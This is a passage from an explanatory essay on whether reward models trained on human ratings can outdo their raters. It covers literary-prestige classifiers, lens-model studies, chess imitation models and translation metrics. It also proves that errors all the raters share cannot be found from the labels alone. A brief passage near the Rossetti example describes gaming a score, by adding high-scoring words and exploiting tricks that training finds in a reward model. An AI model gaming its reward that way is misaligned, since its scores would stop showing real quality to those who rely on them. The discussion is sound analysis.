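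Kripke takes Wittgenstein to accept that no such fact exists. On this reading, we say that a child means plus once her answers agree often enough with the answers we would give, and we rely on checking one another instead of on a private fact. Many Wittgenstein scholars reject this reading. They point out that he goes on to say that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, which suggests that he thought the sceptic had started from a mistake.

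The argument about labels depends only on the least disputed part of Kripke's puzzle, that past cases don't by themselves settle new ones. The puzzle is about which answer is correct, not which one a trained reward model will give, since anyone can run the model and read off the score. For example, if the tutors have never seen a story told backwards, the puzzle is whether "works better as a whole" already has a correct answer for it or whether the tutors will create one when they decide.

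Kripke's communal answer has much the same implication as Fish's, but it doesn't depend on any special claims about literature. A model could correct one tutor who had strayed from the common practice, but it could hardly correct all twelve.

But the quus puzzle applies to every rule that anyone follows, including addition, and nobody concludes from it that a calculator can't correct a clerk. People agree so reliably about sums that the puzzle makes no practical difference there. They agree far less about stories, so asking what the community would say often gives no answer when the tutors most need one. That difficulty comes from the subject, and the tutors would have it even without a model.

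### A century of poetry reviews

Researchers can test part of what the logic leaves open by hiding some labels and checking whether the model predicts them. Underwood and Jordan Sellers did this in a study of literary prestige. In *How quickly do literary standards change?* (2015), they introduced a draft, released their code and data, and invited public criticism. They published the final version a year later.

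For that version, Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, collected 360 volumes of poetry that had drawn notice from fourteen selective British and American periodicals between 1820 and 1919, nearly all of them through a review. They drew another 360 from the same century at random from a large digital library, excluding authors already in the reviewed group. The label recorded attention rather than praise, so a volume counted as reviewed even if the review was harsh.

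The model used only the frequencies of the 3,200 most common words. It gave each word a positive or negative weight and combined the weighted frequencies into a probability that the volume came from the reviewed group. With 3,200 adjustable weights and only 720 books, infinitely many combinations of weights would normally sort every training book correctly, and most of them would be useless on a new book. Underwood and Sellers therefore hid one author at a time, trained a model on everyone else, and used it to classify the hidden author's work, which took 636 slightly different models.

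| What they tested | Correct |
|---|---|
| All volumes, dividing reviewed from random at a probability of one half | 77.5% |
| All volumes, with the dividing line adjusted for publication date | 79.2% |
| All volumes, using models trained on only a quarter of the century (average) | 76.8% |
| Volumes from before 1840 | 66.7% |
| American and Canadian writers | 83.5% |
| British and Irish writers | 74.7% |
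| Trained human readers, judging single pages | 64% |

The human readers scored 64 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. They were graduate students and professors who worked on the period, and they learned after each guess whether they had been right. Their score suggests that the two groups of books had no difference that an expert would spot at once. It doesn't show that the model was the better reader, because the humans saw one page at a time and the model had whole books.

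The quarter-century result is the most surprising. Literary historians usually describe at least one revolution in English poetry during these years, and Underwood and Sellers had expected to need a new model every twenty years. They had also expected the reviewed and random volumes to be hard to tell apart in the 1840s and 1850s, and easier later as elite and popular taste diverged. Instead, nearly the same word weights separated Byron from obscure poets in 1821 and T. S. Eliot from obscure poets in 1917. The labels came from the reviewers, but neither the reviewers nor the scholars who collected the labels had known how little the reviewers' preferences changed.

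Words such as "dreams", "death", "bitter" and "hollow" raised the predicted chance of a review, while "homes", "kindness" and "valour" lowered it, as did the first person plural, which was common in patriotic and religious verse. The general pattern was a preference for concrete language and a dark tone. This is the kind of cautious explanation that Underwood had in mind. Caution is needed because a word's weight shows only that the word went along with being reviewed, and the exact order of the weights is unstable. Another scholar, Andrew Goldstone, had made both points about the draft, and Underwood and Sellers accepted them.

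Nationality weakens the result somewhat. The digital library drew mainly on American collections, so the random group contained too many Americans, and probably unusually obscure ones. A model could therefore score well by treating American diction as a sign of obscurity. Underwood and Sellers concede that nationality probably confounds the model, though they don't think it explains everything. Gender seems to be less of a problem. Women wrote about a quarter of the books, which were spread fairly evenly across the two groups, and the model's predictions were as accurate for their books as for men's.

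The model wrongly gave later books a steadily higher chance of review, even though reviewed and random volumes were spread evenly over the century. A model trained on the years 1845 to 1869 gave books from the 1870s a higher chance of review than the books it had learned from. This error revealed that the words that distinguished reviewed poetry were becoming more common in all poetry. Perhaps poets were imitating and slightly exaggerating what had already won attention, or perhaps readers formed their taste by contrasting the newest poetry with older work they found embarrassing. Underwood and Sellers don't claim to know which.

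None of this made the model a better judge of poetry than the reviewers. It disagreed with the labels on about one volume in five, and the labels were right in most of those cases because they recorded whether a periodical had reviewed the book. A few labels may have been wrong, since Underwood and Sellers didn't check that every book in the random group had gone unreviewed. A high score for one of those books might have led a researcher to a forgotten notice in the *Fortnightly Review*, but the notice, not the score, would have proved the label wrong.

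### Comparing one set of readers with another

The poetry study used one kind of label, while Underwood's work on genre compares several groups of labellers. Some scholars treat crime fiction as one tradition that runs from the Newgate novels, early nineteenth-century stories about criminals, to Agatha Christie. Others hold that genres change constantly, or that each generation replaces the genres of the last. In *The Life Cycles of Genres*, Underwood (2016) tested these theories by grouping books according to where and how readers had received them, then using models to measure how similar the groups were in wording.

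If a single list had defined crime fiction from the start, a researcher could have learned little from a model about whether the tradition was coherent. With separate lists, a model can be used to test whether the books on one list resemble those on another. The method isn't circular in any damaging sense, because the test could show that they don't.

Underwood (2018), in *The Historical Significance of Textual Distances*, sets out one way to make such comparisons. He drew 100 volumes from each of 32 categories that librarians had used for fiction. For each category he trained a model to tell its books from a random sample of fiction with the same spread of dates. He then took two categories, $a$ and $b$, and had both models rank the books in $a$ and both rank the books in $b$. If $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the correlations between the two models' rankings, the distance between the categories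 is

$$d = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\operatorname{arctanh}\rho_a + \operatorname{arctanh}\rho_b\bigr).$$

Unrelated rankings give a distance of 0. If both correlations are 0.8, the distance is about −1.10, and lower values mean closer categories.

The random samples matter because language changes. Books that librarians gave the subject heading "Humor" have an average date of 1925, while those given the genre label "Humor" average 1990. A common method that compared the books' topics without adjusting for date did not place these two categories next to each other. The paired models put them close together, because each had learned what set its books apart from other fiction of the same period. The subject heading and genre label for fantasy were relatively far apart, whereas detective stories and mysteries stayed close.

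Underwood also tested whether any measure based on wording corresponded to something outside the text. He compared the measures with how often librarians had given the same book both labels in a pair of categories, across some 138,000 titles. Distances based on topics correlated with this overlap at between 0.33 and 0.38. That is moderate support, and he warns that the overlap is itself an unreliable benchmark, since 223 of the 496 pairs had no book in common.

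Underwood gives the fullest version of this work in *Machine Learning and Human Perspective* (2020). He trained models on books categorised by people ranging from Edwardian advertisers to present-day librarians. Historians of science fiction have often seen a break between the nineteenth-century "scientific romance" and the later genre, partly because the name changed. In the models, scientific romance and science fiction were more continuous than fantasy was over the same two centuries, although fantasy's name changed less. Underwood argues that learning algorithms are bad at being objective and good at absorbing the perspectives of whoever supplied the evidence. The critic had made much the same observation in 2017, as a complaint.

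A match between two groups' models shows only that the groups picked out books with similar wording. The Edwardian advertisers and the librarians could both have been wrong about what makes a book science fiction, if there is a fact of the matter.

### Da, Fish and the charge of triviality

In 2019 the literary scholar Nan Z. Da published a long attack on computational literary studies, the field in which Underwood works. She checked the statistics of several published projects and reported technical errors, faulty logic and confused concepts. *Unjust Readings* (Barrett, 2025) quotes her verdict on the field: "what is robust is obvious … and what is not obvious is not robust". Da also thought researchers should make sure they couldn't get the same result faster and more accurately by reading the books.

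This is a better objection than the charge of circularity because it can apply to some studies and not others. It is fairly weak against the poetry study, whose main result held when the training data came from a single quarter-century and was far from obvious to the people who found it. A sceptic could still say that selective journals were never likely to notice sentimental verse about home and religion, and that this explains much of the accuracy. But the sceptic would probably not have predicted so little change between 1840 and 1919. Reading wouldn't have been quicker either, because there were 720 volumes and no agreed way to compare one reader's impressions of 1850 with another's of 1910.

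Da's statistics have also had critics. Barrett notes that Da later acknowledged numerous errors in the article, and takes this as a sign that even "statistically sound" isn't a settled notion. That seems too generous to the field, because Da's errors don't correct anyone else's. Each project she examined still has to be judged on its own numbers.

Fish wrote an afterword to the dispute. According to Barrett, he said that he had no real expertise in the field and that this didn't matter, because his objections were theoretical and he knew "in advance" that such analyses would fail. He argued that they either dress up an ordinary literary hunch in numbers or draw conclusions that the numbers can't support.

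Fish's reasons go back to the 1970s. His 2019 essay *If You Count It, They Will Come* retells his favourite example, in which a scholar counted the long series of phrases in Jonathan Swift's prose and concluded that Swift had "a fertile and well-stocked mind". Fish replied that the same count could equally well show an anal-retentive personality, or a reluctance to reach the end of a sentence. He says the data alone support either no conclusion or any conclusion. Here again, one set of observations fits many rules, and Fish is right that counting more phrases wouldn't help.

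A supervised model starts with labels. Underwood and Sellers began with a record of what editors had chosen to review and asked which words went with those choices, rather than counting gloomy words and then guessing what they meant. The link between wording and readers was therefore part of the data. They also had a hypothesis before they looked for a pattern, as Fish recommends, and the pattern contradicted it.

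Fish also objects to patterns that nobody noticed before a computer found them. If you saw the letters H, E, L and P on a pavement and then learned that drips from a gutter had made them, you would stop wondering what the message was, because nobody had sent one. Similarly, he argues, an author is unlikely to have intended a pattern too deep for readers to see, and without an intention the pattern has no meaning.

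That may be a fair warning to someone who wants to know what Christina Rossetti meant, but it has little force against a study of what editors chose, for a reason Fish himself gives. He allows that we can ask what it means that poetry has lost its public role while the number of poets keeps growing, although nobody planned this. He calls this intellectual history and distinguishes it from interpretation. Underwood could accept the label "intellectual history". In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, written about a different dispute, over whether language models have any access to meaning, Underwood observed that historians regularly find meaning in folktale motifs, ruins and political trends that never had a single author.

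Barrett's reply to Fish is partly a joke. He counts the words of the afterword and finds that 280 of its 630 concern Fish's lack of expertise. He admits that the exercise is banal, but it raises awkward questions, such as whether quoting someone counts as arguing. He says that anyone who counts has to answer these questions openly, whereas critics who simply read can leave their assumptions unstated. Stating them is an advantage because it lets other people see exactly what to dispute, but it doesn't make the assumptions good. For example, Underwood and Sellers chose their periodicals by asking friends who studied the period and then keeping the most selective titles, and a reader who knows this can still think they chose badly.

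### Studying readers and training a chatbot

Underwood's defence of circularity depends on his using models to learn about the people who supplied the labels, so their prejudices are part of what he wants to find. When the data are biased, he usually sees a reason to collect more and train other models with different biases. He contrasts this with a company that offers a language model to the public and has to make that one model acceptable to many audiences, while a historian can keep the different perspectives separate.

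Developers also use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, so the chatbot learns any mistakes in them. Underwood and Sellers learned something about literary history from the steady rise in predicted reviews, but if a reward model's scores drifted in a similar way, the developer would be training a chatbot to follow the drift.

The last line of Rossetti's poem "Echo" is "As long ago, my love, how long ago." Its words made almost no difference to the poetry model's predicted chance of a review. Underwood and Sellers think a judge of poems would be wrong to give the line so little weight, since it suits the poem beautifully. This did no harm in their study. But if a poet had revised her work until the model's score stopped rising, she would have had no reason to keep a line like Rossetti's, and she would have added words that raised the score, such as "shuddering" and "hollow". She could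 even have shuffled the finished poem into nonsense without lowering its score, because the score depended only on how often each word occurred. A reward model does take account of word order, so shuffling would probably fail, though training may turn up other tricks.

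## Can a model of the raters be more consistent than the raters?

Decades before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists were fitting formulas to people's judgements. They found that a formula fitted only to one person's judgements often predicted the truth better than that person did, because it removed the inconsistency in how the person applied their own standards.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that scores each patient on several scales. To model a clinician, a researcher finds the weighted sum of the scales that best matches the clinician's own ratings. The researcher uses the patients' real condition only afterwards, to test how accurate the clinician and the formula are. Goldberg worked out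 when the formula would be more valid than the clinician, then used the clinicians' data to check whether real clinical judgement met those conditions.

Psychologists call it "bootstrapping" when they replace a judge with a model of that judge. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method.)

### The lens model

Researchers usually analyse these cases with the lens model, which Brunswik published in 1952 and Tucker expressed as an equation in 1964. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) defines the model's terms and applies it to five decades of studies.

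Suppose a tutor gives each story a mark, and that there is some true measure of how good each story is. Researchers describe every story by the same few cues, such as how quiet the ending is and how well the plot holds together. They fit one weighted sum of the cues to the tutor's marks and another to the true measure. The tutor's accuracy is then

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}.$$

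Each symbol stands for a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

| Symbol | Correlation between | What it measures for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | The tutor's marks and the true measure | How accurate the tutor is |
| $R_e$ | The true measure and the weighted sum that best predicts it | How far the cues reveal a story's quality |
| $R_s$ | The tutor's marks and the weighted sum that best predicts them | How consistently the tutor applies the same weights |
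| $G$ | The two weighted sums | How well the tutor's weights match the right ones |
| $C$ | What the two weighted sums leave unexplained | Whether the tutor notices something real that the sums miss |

A formula always gives the same mark to stories with the same cues. If it replaces the tutor, $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the accuracy is $GR_e$.

Suppose $G = 0.8$, $R_e = R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0$. The tutor's accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or about 0.39, and the formula's is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. Now suppose the tutor can also recognize unconvincing dialogue, which none of the cues record, and that this raises $C$ to 0.4. The second term adds 0.20, so the tutor's accuracy rises to 0.60, while the formula's stays at 0.56. The two would be equally accurate if $C$ were about 0.33.

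The clinicians had some of this advantage. The part of their ratings that a linear formula missed was correlated with the part of the patients' condition that a linear formula missed, so that part of their ratings contained real information about the patients.

A low $R_s$ doesn't always mean that the judge is careless. A tutor who consistently applied a complicated rule would also have a low $R_s$ if no weighted sum could reproduce the rule. Asking the tutor to mark the same stories twice would help tell these cases apart.

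### What the formula keeps

The formula removes the tutor's inconsistency but keeps the tutor's weights, including any that are wrong. Suppose that, of the two cues, only plot affects a story's quality, but the tutor weights plot and quietness equally. If the two cues vary equally and independently across the stories, $G$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. With $R_e$ and $R_s$ still at 0.7 and $C$ at 0, the tutor reaches 0.35 and the formula 0.49. A formula with the right weights would reach 0.70.

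If accuracy is measured against the tutors' own settled view, the correct weights include their taste for quiet endings. $G$ is then 1 for a tutor who shares the group's weights. With $C$ at zero, this tutor's accuracy is $R_eR_s$ and the formula's is $R_e$, so the formula follows the group's standard more closely than the tutor does. A model of the raters can most easily exceed them in this sense.

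Correcting a judge's weights requires information from outside the judge. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to show people the right answer after each judgement or to describe their own weights to them.

### How often the formula wins

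Karelaia and Hogarth gathered 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 combinations of task and setting and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of the formulas fitted to their judgements was 0.64. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks instead of 259.

On average, the formulas outperformed the judges in every type of task and for every type of judge. But the gap was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. The experts' weights matched the right ones less well than the novices' did, with a $G$ of 0.68 against 0.83, although their tasks were also less predictable. The experts nearly closed the gap because of their higher $C$, which averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experience lets people use information in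 ways that a weighted sum can't capture.

The formula's advantage was also smaller when judges had to infer the values of the cues themselves (0.05) than when the experimenters supplied them (0.10). Reading a story is more like inferring the cues, since tutors have to judge for themselves how well a plot holds together.

These averages probably overstate how well the formulas do. Many of the laboratory papers gave no value for $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. That was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data, but it ruled out the judges noticing anything the formulas missed. Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated the formulas' accuracy from the judgements used to fit them, and they acknowledge that only a test on new cases would settle the matter. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier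 reviews failed to correct for measurement error and other features of the studies' design. After later corrections of this kind, the formulas were still more accurate than the judges, and they were more successful when accuracy was measured against an objective fact.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that the advantage grew when the task was more predictable and the judge less consistent. They note that Colin Camerer reached similar conclusions in a 1981 paper on the general conditions for bootstrapping to succeed. This fits the equation, because consistency improves accuracy more when the cues are informative, and a judge who is already consistent has little to gain.

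Unlike these formulas, a reward model reads the whole answer and isn't limited to a weighted sum of a few cues. It can learn that a loud ending works after a long preparation and fails without one, so it might keep some of what made the experts hard to beat. But a large neural network can also memorise individual verdicts, including bad ones a tutor gave when tired, which a formula with ten weights has no room to do. A reward model that did so would reproduce the random error that the psychologists' formulas left out.

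### When a majority is better than its members

A reward model usually learns from several people, so some of their random errors can cancel out, as they do in a vote. Suppose that three raters judge a pair independently and each picks the better story 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

A majority of three raters is therefore right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven would be right 92 per cent. But voting lowers accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven only 25 per cent.

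An average of 70 per cent can come from a mixture of the two. Suppose each rater is right 90 per cent of the time on two thirds of the pairs, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest, where the better story has a loud ending. A majority vote of three raters would be right on 97 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second, or 72 per cent overall. A majority vote of a huge panel would get all of the first group right and all of the second wrong, for a total of 67 per cent. This is slightly worse than a single rater because the raters share the error in the second group.

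Whether choices based on a model of the raters always match the majority's depends on how the model's scores are used. When the tutors split nine to three, someone who always picks the story with the higher fitted score will side with the nine every time. A program that chose at random, using the model's 75 per cent probability for the majority's story, would side with the three in a quarter of cases, as would a tutor drawn at random.

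### Chess players and their blunders

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this difference on chess, where the results of games measure skill. They wanted to know whether a model that only imitated weak players could play better than any of them.

The researchers used records of about a billion human games played on the website Lichess from January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, a second with a limit of 1300 and a third with a limit of 1500. The models were small language models with 50 million adjustable weights. They learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the rules or shown a board. The records included the moves and the result, but no ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.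 A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with its learned probability. In the usual scheme, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a split of 75 to 25 becomes 90 to 10. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely option.

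At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above the best players in their data. At a temperature of 1, they didn't exceed those players. The third model didn't exceed its 1500 limit at any temperature.

A short proof explains why a model that copies perfectly can't win at a temperature of 1. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. If each of the $k$ players is equally likely to have supplied the move for any position, the model learns the average

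$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

The model's expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model instead plays the move with the most support. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model will beat the best player at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always playing the most likely move.

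This works even with a single player. If someone usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, the random moves are spread over many possibilities, so the best move is still the most likely one. A model that always plays the most likely move will do better than the person it learned from. This resembles the psychologists' result, since both methods recover a habit that the person follows imperfectly.

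Most of the gain came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the first model's chance of winning after its moves. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

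The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its players were too alike. They counted the moves that people made in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a careless player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like a careless player rated 2000. If so, stronger players share more of their mistakes, and a vote can't correct shared mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but three models are a small sample, and the limits changed the players' skill as well as their variety. The researchers could also measure variety only in common positions, which left out most of the middle of the game.

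Zhang and colleagues write that lowering the temperature removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. The model will settle on a move only if it is fairly popular among the players.

### One wrong answer or many

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model might outperform everyone it learned from. In "denoising", independent mistakes cancel out, as in the chess study. In "selection", different people know about different subjects, and the model learns to follow whoever knows the subject at hand. In "generalization", the model combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

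The researchers tested all three with simulated experts and a large set of invented facts, which no language model could have learned beforehand. For denoising, they gave each expert a random mixture of true and false beliefs and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

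The most popular answer can be right even when most voters are wrong, provided the wrong votes are split among many answers. If 100 experts are asked where someone was born, and 20 name the right town while the other 80 name dozens of different ones, the right town still gets the most votes. But reward models usually learn from comparisons of two answers, so every mistaken rater votes for the same wrong one. If raters are right less than half the time on some kind of pair, pooling their votes doesn't correct their errors.

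Selection works even when people outside a subject share the same misconceptions, as long as they tend to keep quiet about it. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\bigr] > 0.$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training data came from $a$. So, on average, the experts who do better on a question must be more likely to have answered it. In the experiments, a model trained on data from experts who each knew 10 per cent of the facts, or even 1 per cent, reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

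Rater pools often don't meet this condition. If a company assigns pairs at random, every tutor is equally likely to judge any given pair, so the second bracket is always zero, and so is the whole expression. The company could change this by sending crime stories to the tutors who know crime fiction. It would need a way to identify them, and the tutors' confidence might be a poor guide.

Generalization was harder. The researchers tested it with questions that required linking two facts known to different experts. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew the author's birthplace. A language model with a billion weights answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. Varying the wording of the individual facts in the training data raised the model's score to 37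 per cent. Its score rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step, but each step then used a fact that a single expert knew, so the researchers count this as selection.

All these experts were simulated, so the researchers could make their errors as independent as they liked. Real raters who have read the same handbook will share more errors. The taxonomy also leaves out discovery, where a model finds a fact or skill that nobody in the data had, even in part.

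### Translators, crowds and metrics

Machine translation seems to offer a case of programs judging better than people. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2020 results of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. WMT had used crowd workers to score the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators to score the English-to-German ones.

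Freitag and his colleagues hired professional translators to rejudge many of the same translations. Three of them read each passage in the context of the whole document and marked every error, up to five per passage. A major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one. The new ranking of systems had little in common with WMT's for German and was negatively correlated with it for Chinese. Almost all the automatic metrics, programs that score translations, agreed with the professionals better than WMT's human scores did. Freitag and his colleagues concluded that metrics built on pretrained embeddings, numerical representations of text from language models, could outperform crowd workers.

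This would show that a model had exceeded its own raters only if the metrics had learned from those crowd workers or people like them. Freitag and colleagues don't list each metric's training labels, but they mention that the developers of COMET, one of these metrics, had fine-tuned it on error annotations of the same general type as the professionals' new ones. A metric that learned from such annotations would have learned from better raters than the crowd, so beating the crowd wouldn't show that it had exceeded its own raters.

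The result also held for metrics that hadn't learned from any raters. The older ones, which mostly count shared words or characters, averaged a rank correlation of 0.68 with the professionals on English to German, compared with 0.64 for all the metrics. Since counting shared words could do better than the human scores, the study is better evidence of how weak those scores were than of what a metric can learn from people.

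Some of that weakness was probably random error, because WMT had collected fewer than one usable rating per passage on average, while the professionals gave three. But WMT's raters also shared an error. Linguists had produced one of the German translations by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, whereas the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think raters without professional training prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

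The metrics were also poor at judging the best translations. The professionals ranked all the human translations above all the machine ones. The metrics ranked the machine translations fairly well, but when the researchers added human translations to the set, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for Chinese.

More recent comparisons are mixed. In 2025, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million weights, on the harder pairs from a reward model benchmark. The task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86 per cent of the time and the much larger GPT-4o 80 per cent. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi was right 59 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. Because the human ratings defined the correct answers, the test could not show whether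 either model was better than the raters.

Gehrmann also asked several AI models whether articles supported their summaries, using thousands of examples that people had already judged. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of that year, agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, while the human raters agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Yet none of the general-purpose models' answers had a correlation above 0.50 with the human verdicts, while an older metric made for the task reached 0.59. Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the two models relied on similar features of the text, which may not be the right ones. He acknowledges that quirks in the human labels may have lowered the models' correlations. The older metric was trained on labels from the same collection, so it may have done better partly by learning those quirks.

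## Can labels alone expose an error that all the raters share?

Fitting a model to many labels can remove errors that differ between raters, but an error they all make stays in the labels. Studying the labels alone, however closely, can't expose that error, as a little algebra shows.

In the earlier example, the loud story (B) was better by 0.5, but the tutors' taste for restraint put it 0.7 behind the quiet one (A). Restraint could instead be part of merit, with A really better by 0.7 and the tutors unbiased. They would still put A ahead by 0.7, and about two thirds of them would still choose it.

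More generally, write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $x$ as the truth plus an error, $f(x) + e_i(x)$. For any function $h$,

$$f(x) + e_i(x) = \bigl[f(x) + h(x)\bigr] + \bigl[e_i(x) - h(x)\bigr].$$

Adding $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every rater's error doesn't change any label. In the example, $h$ is 1.2. If $h$ were 0.6 instead, half of the tutors' taste would be error and half would be insight, and A would be better by 0.1.

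More labels don't help expose a shared error. Even if the tutors judged every pair of stories ever written, "restraint is part of merit" would fit their verdicts exactly as well as "all the tutors overrate restraint". Training uses only the stories and the labels, so it would produce the same reward model in both cases, and nothing in that data would show whether the model was accurate or biased.

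### What disagreement reveals

Suppose three tutors all overrate stories with quiet endings, by 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 points. Subtracting one tutor's average mark from another's for the same stories cancels the stories' merit and leaves the difference between the tutors' errors. With enough marks, a researcher could find that the second tutor favours quiet endings by 0.3 points more than the first, and the third by 0.6 more. But errors of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 would produce the same differences, as would errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The researcher can therefore rank the tutors by how much they favour quiet endings, but can't tell which of them, if any, marks those stories accurately.

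Shared errors undermine the common practice of estimating each rater's reliability from how often that rater agrees with the others. The method works when raters err independently. But if eleven tutors overrate quiet endings and the twelfth doesn't, it will give the twelfth the lowest reliability.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study what someone can decide from such labels. They consider a student model trained on a weighted mix of labels from several imperfect supervisors, which could be people or programs. They prove that two situations can produce identical labels but require opposite decisions.

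Their example has two supervisors, who could be two tutors marking stories. Each story has three traits, and each trait is equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of the others. Let $u$ be 1 for a quiet ending and −1 for a loud one, $z$ be 1 for a long story and −1 for a short one, and $v$ be 1 for an ironic tone and −1 for an earnest one. The tutors' marks are

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

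Both tutors like long stories. The first also likes quiet, ironic ones, and the second likes loud, earnest ones. The student model can detect the ending and the length but not the tone, so it learns $2u + z$ from the first tutor and $-2u + z$ from the second.

A story's true merit is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in one world and $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$ in the other. The errors in the table are average squared differences from true merit.

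| | Quiet, ironic stories are better | Loud, earnest stories are better |
|---|---|---|
| First tutor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a model trained on the first tutor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Does the model improve on the first tutor? | No | Yes |
| Best weight for the first tutor's marks in a mix | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The second tutor's results are the same with the columns swapped. The marks are identical in both worlds, and so is any model trained on them. Any method for deciding whether the model improves on the first tutor will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The safest mix gives the tutors equal weight, and its loss is 0.25 higher than that of the best mix in either world.

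Neither tutor is much good in this example, since giving every story a mark of 0 would have an error of only 1.25. The example proves that labels can fail to settle an important decision, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

Li and Cai measure error by squared differences and assume that the student is a linear learner, which means that training on a mix of two people's labels gives the same mix of the models trained on each person's labels. This assumption holds for fitting a new final layer to a fixed language model, but generally not for adjusting the whole model, as developers usually do with reward models. Raters also usually give comparisons instead of marks. The exact figures depend on these assumptions, but the basic argument about $h$ holds without them, because no training method can respond to a difference that is absent from its data.

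### Inferring what people want from what they do

AI researchers face the same problem when they try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that a program knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and must split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's goals by scoring every outcome they might bring about. The planner turns those goals into actions and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

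They prove that any goals at all fit the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The tutors' verdicts, for example, fit all of these accounts:

- The tutors want good stories but have a bias towards quiet endings.
- They want nothing, and choose by reflex.
- They want exactly what they choose and never make a mistake.
- They want the opposite of what they choose and always get it wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations favors the last three accounts, absurd as they are, over the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an account. The three absurd accounts need only the verdicts and a few extra lines, but the sensible one has to describe both the tutors' goals and their biases. Simplicity also can't separate a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goals and the planner gives an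 account that fits equally well and is hardly any longer.

The result about opposites has a short proof, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and their arguments for this are informal. One is that people's views of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions, so any particular account must contain much detail that the behaviour doesn't supply.

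Developers of reward models avoid the problem by assuming an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula treats departures from a rater's preference as random, so it counts any systematic error as part of the preference. For A and B, it gives the quiet story its full lead of 0.7. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of assumption, known as noisy rationality, leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same mistake.

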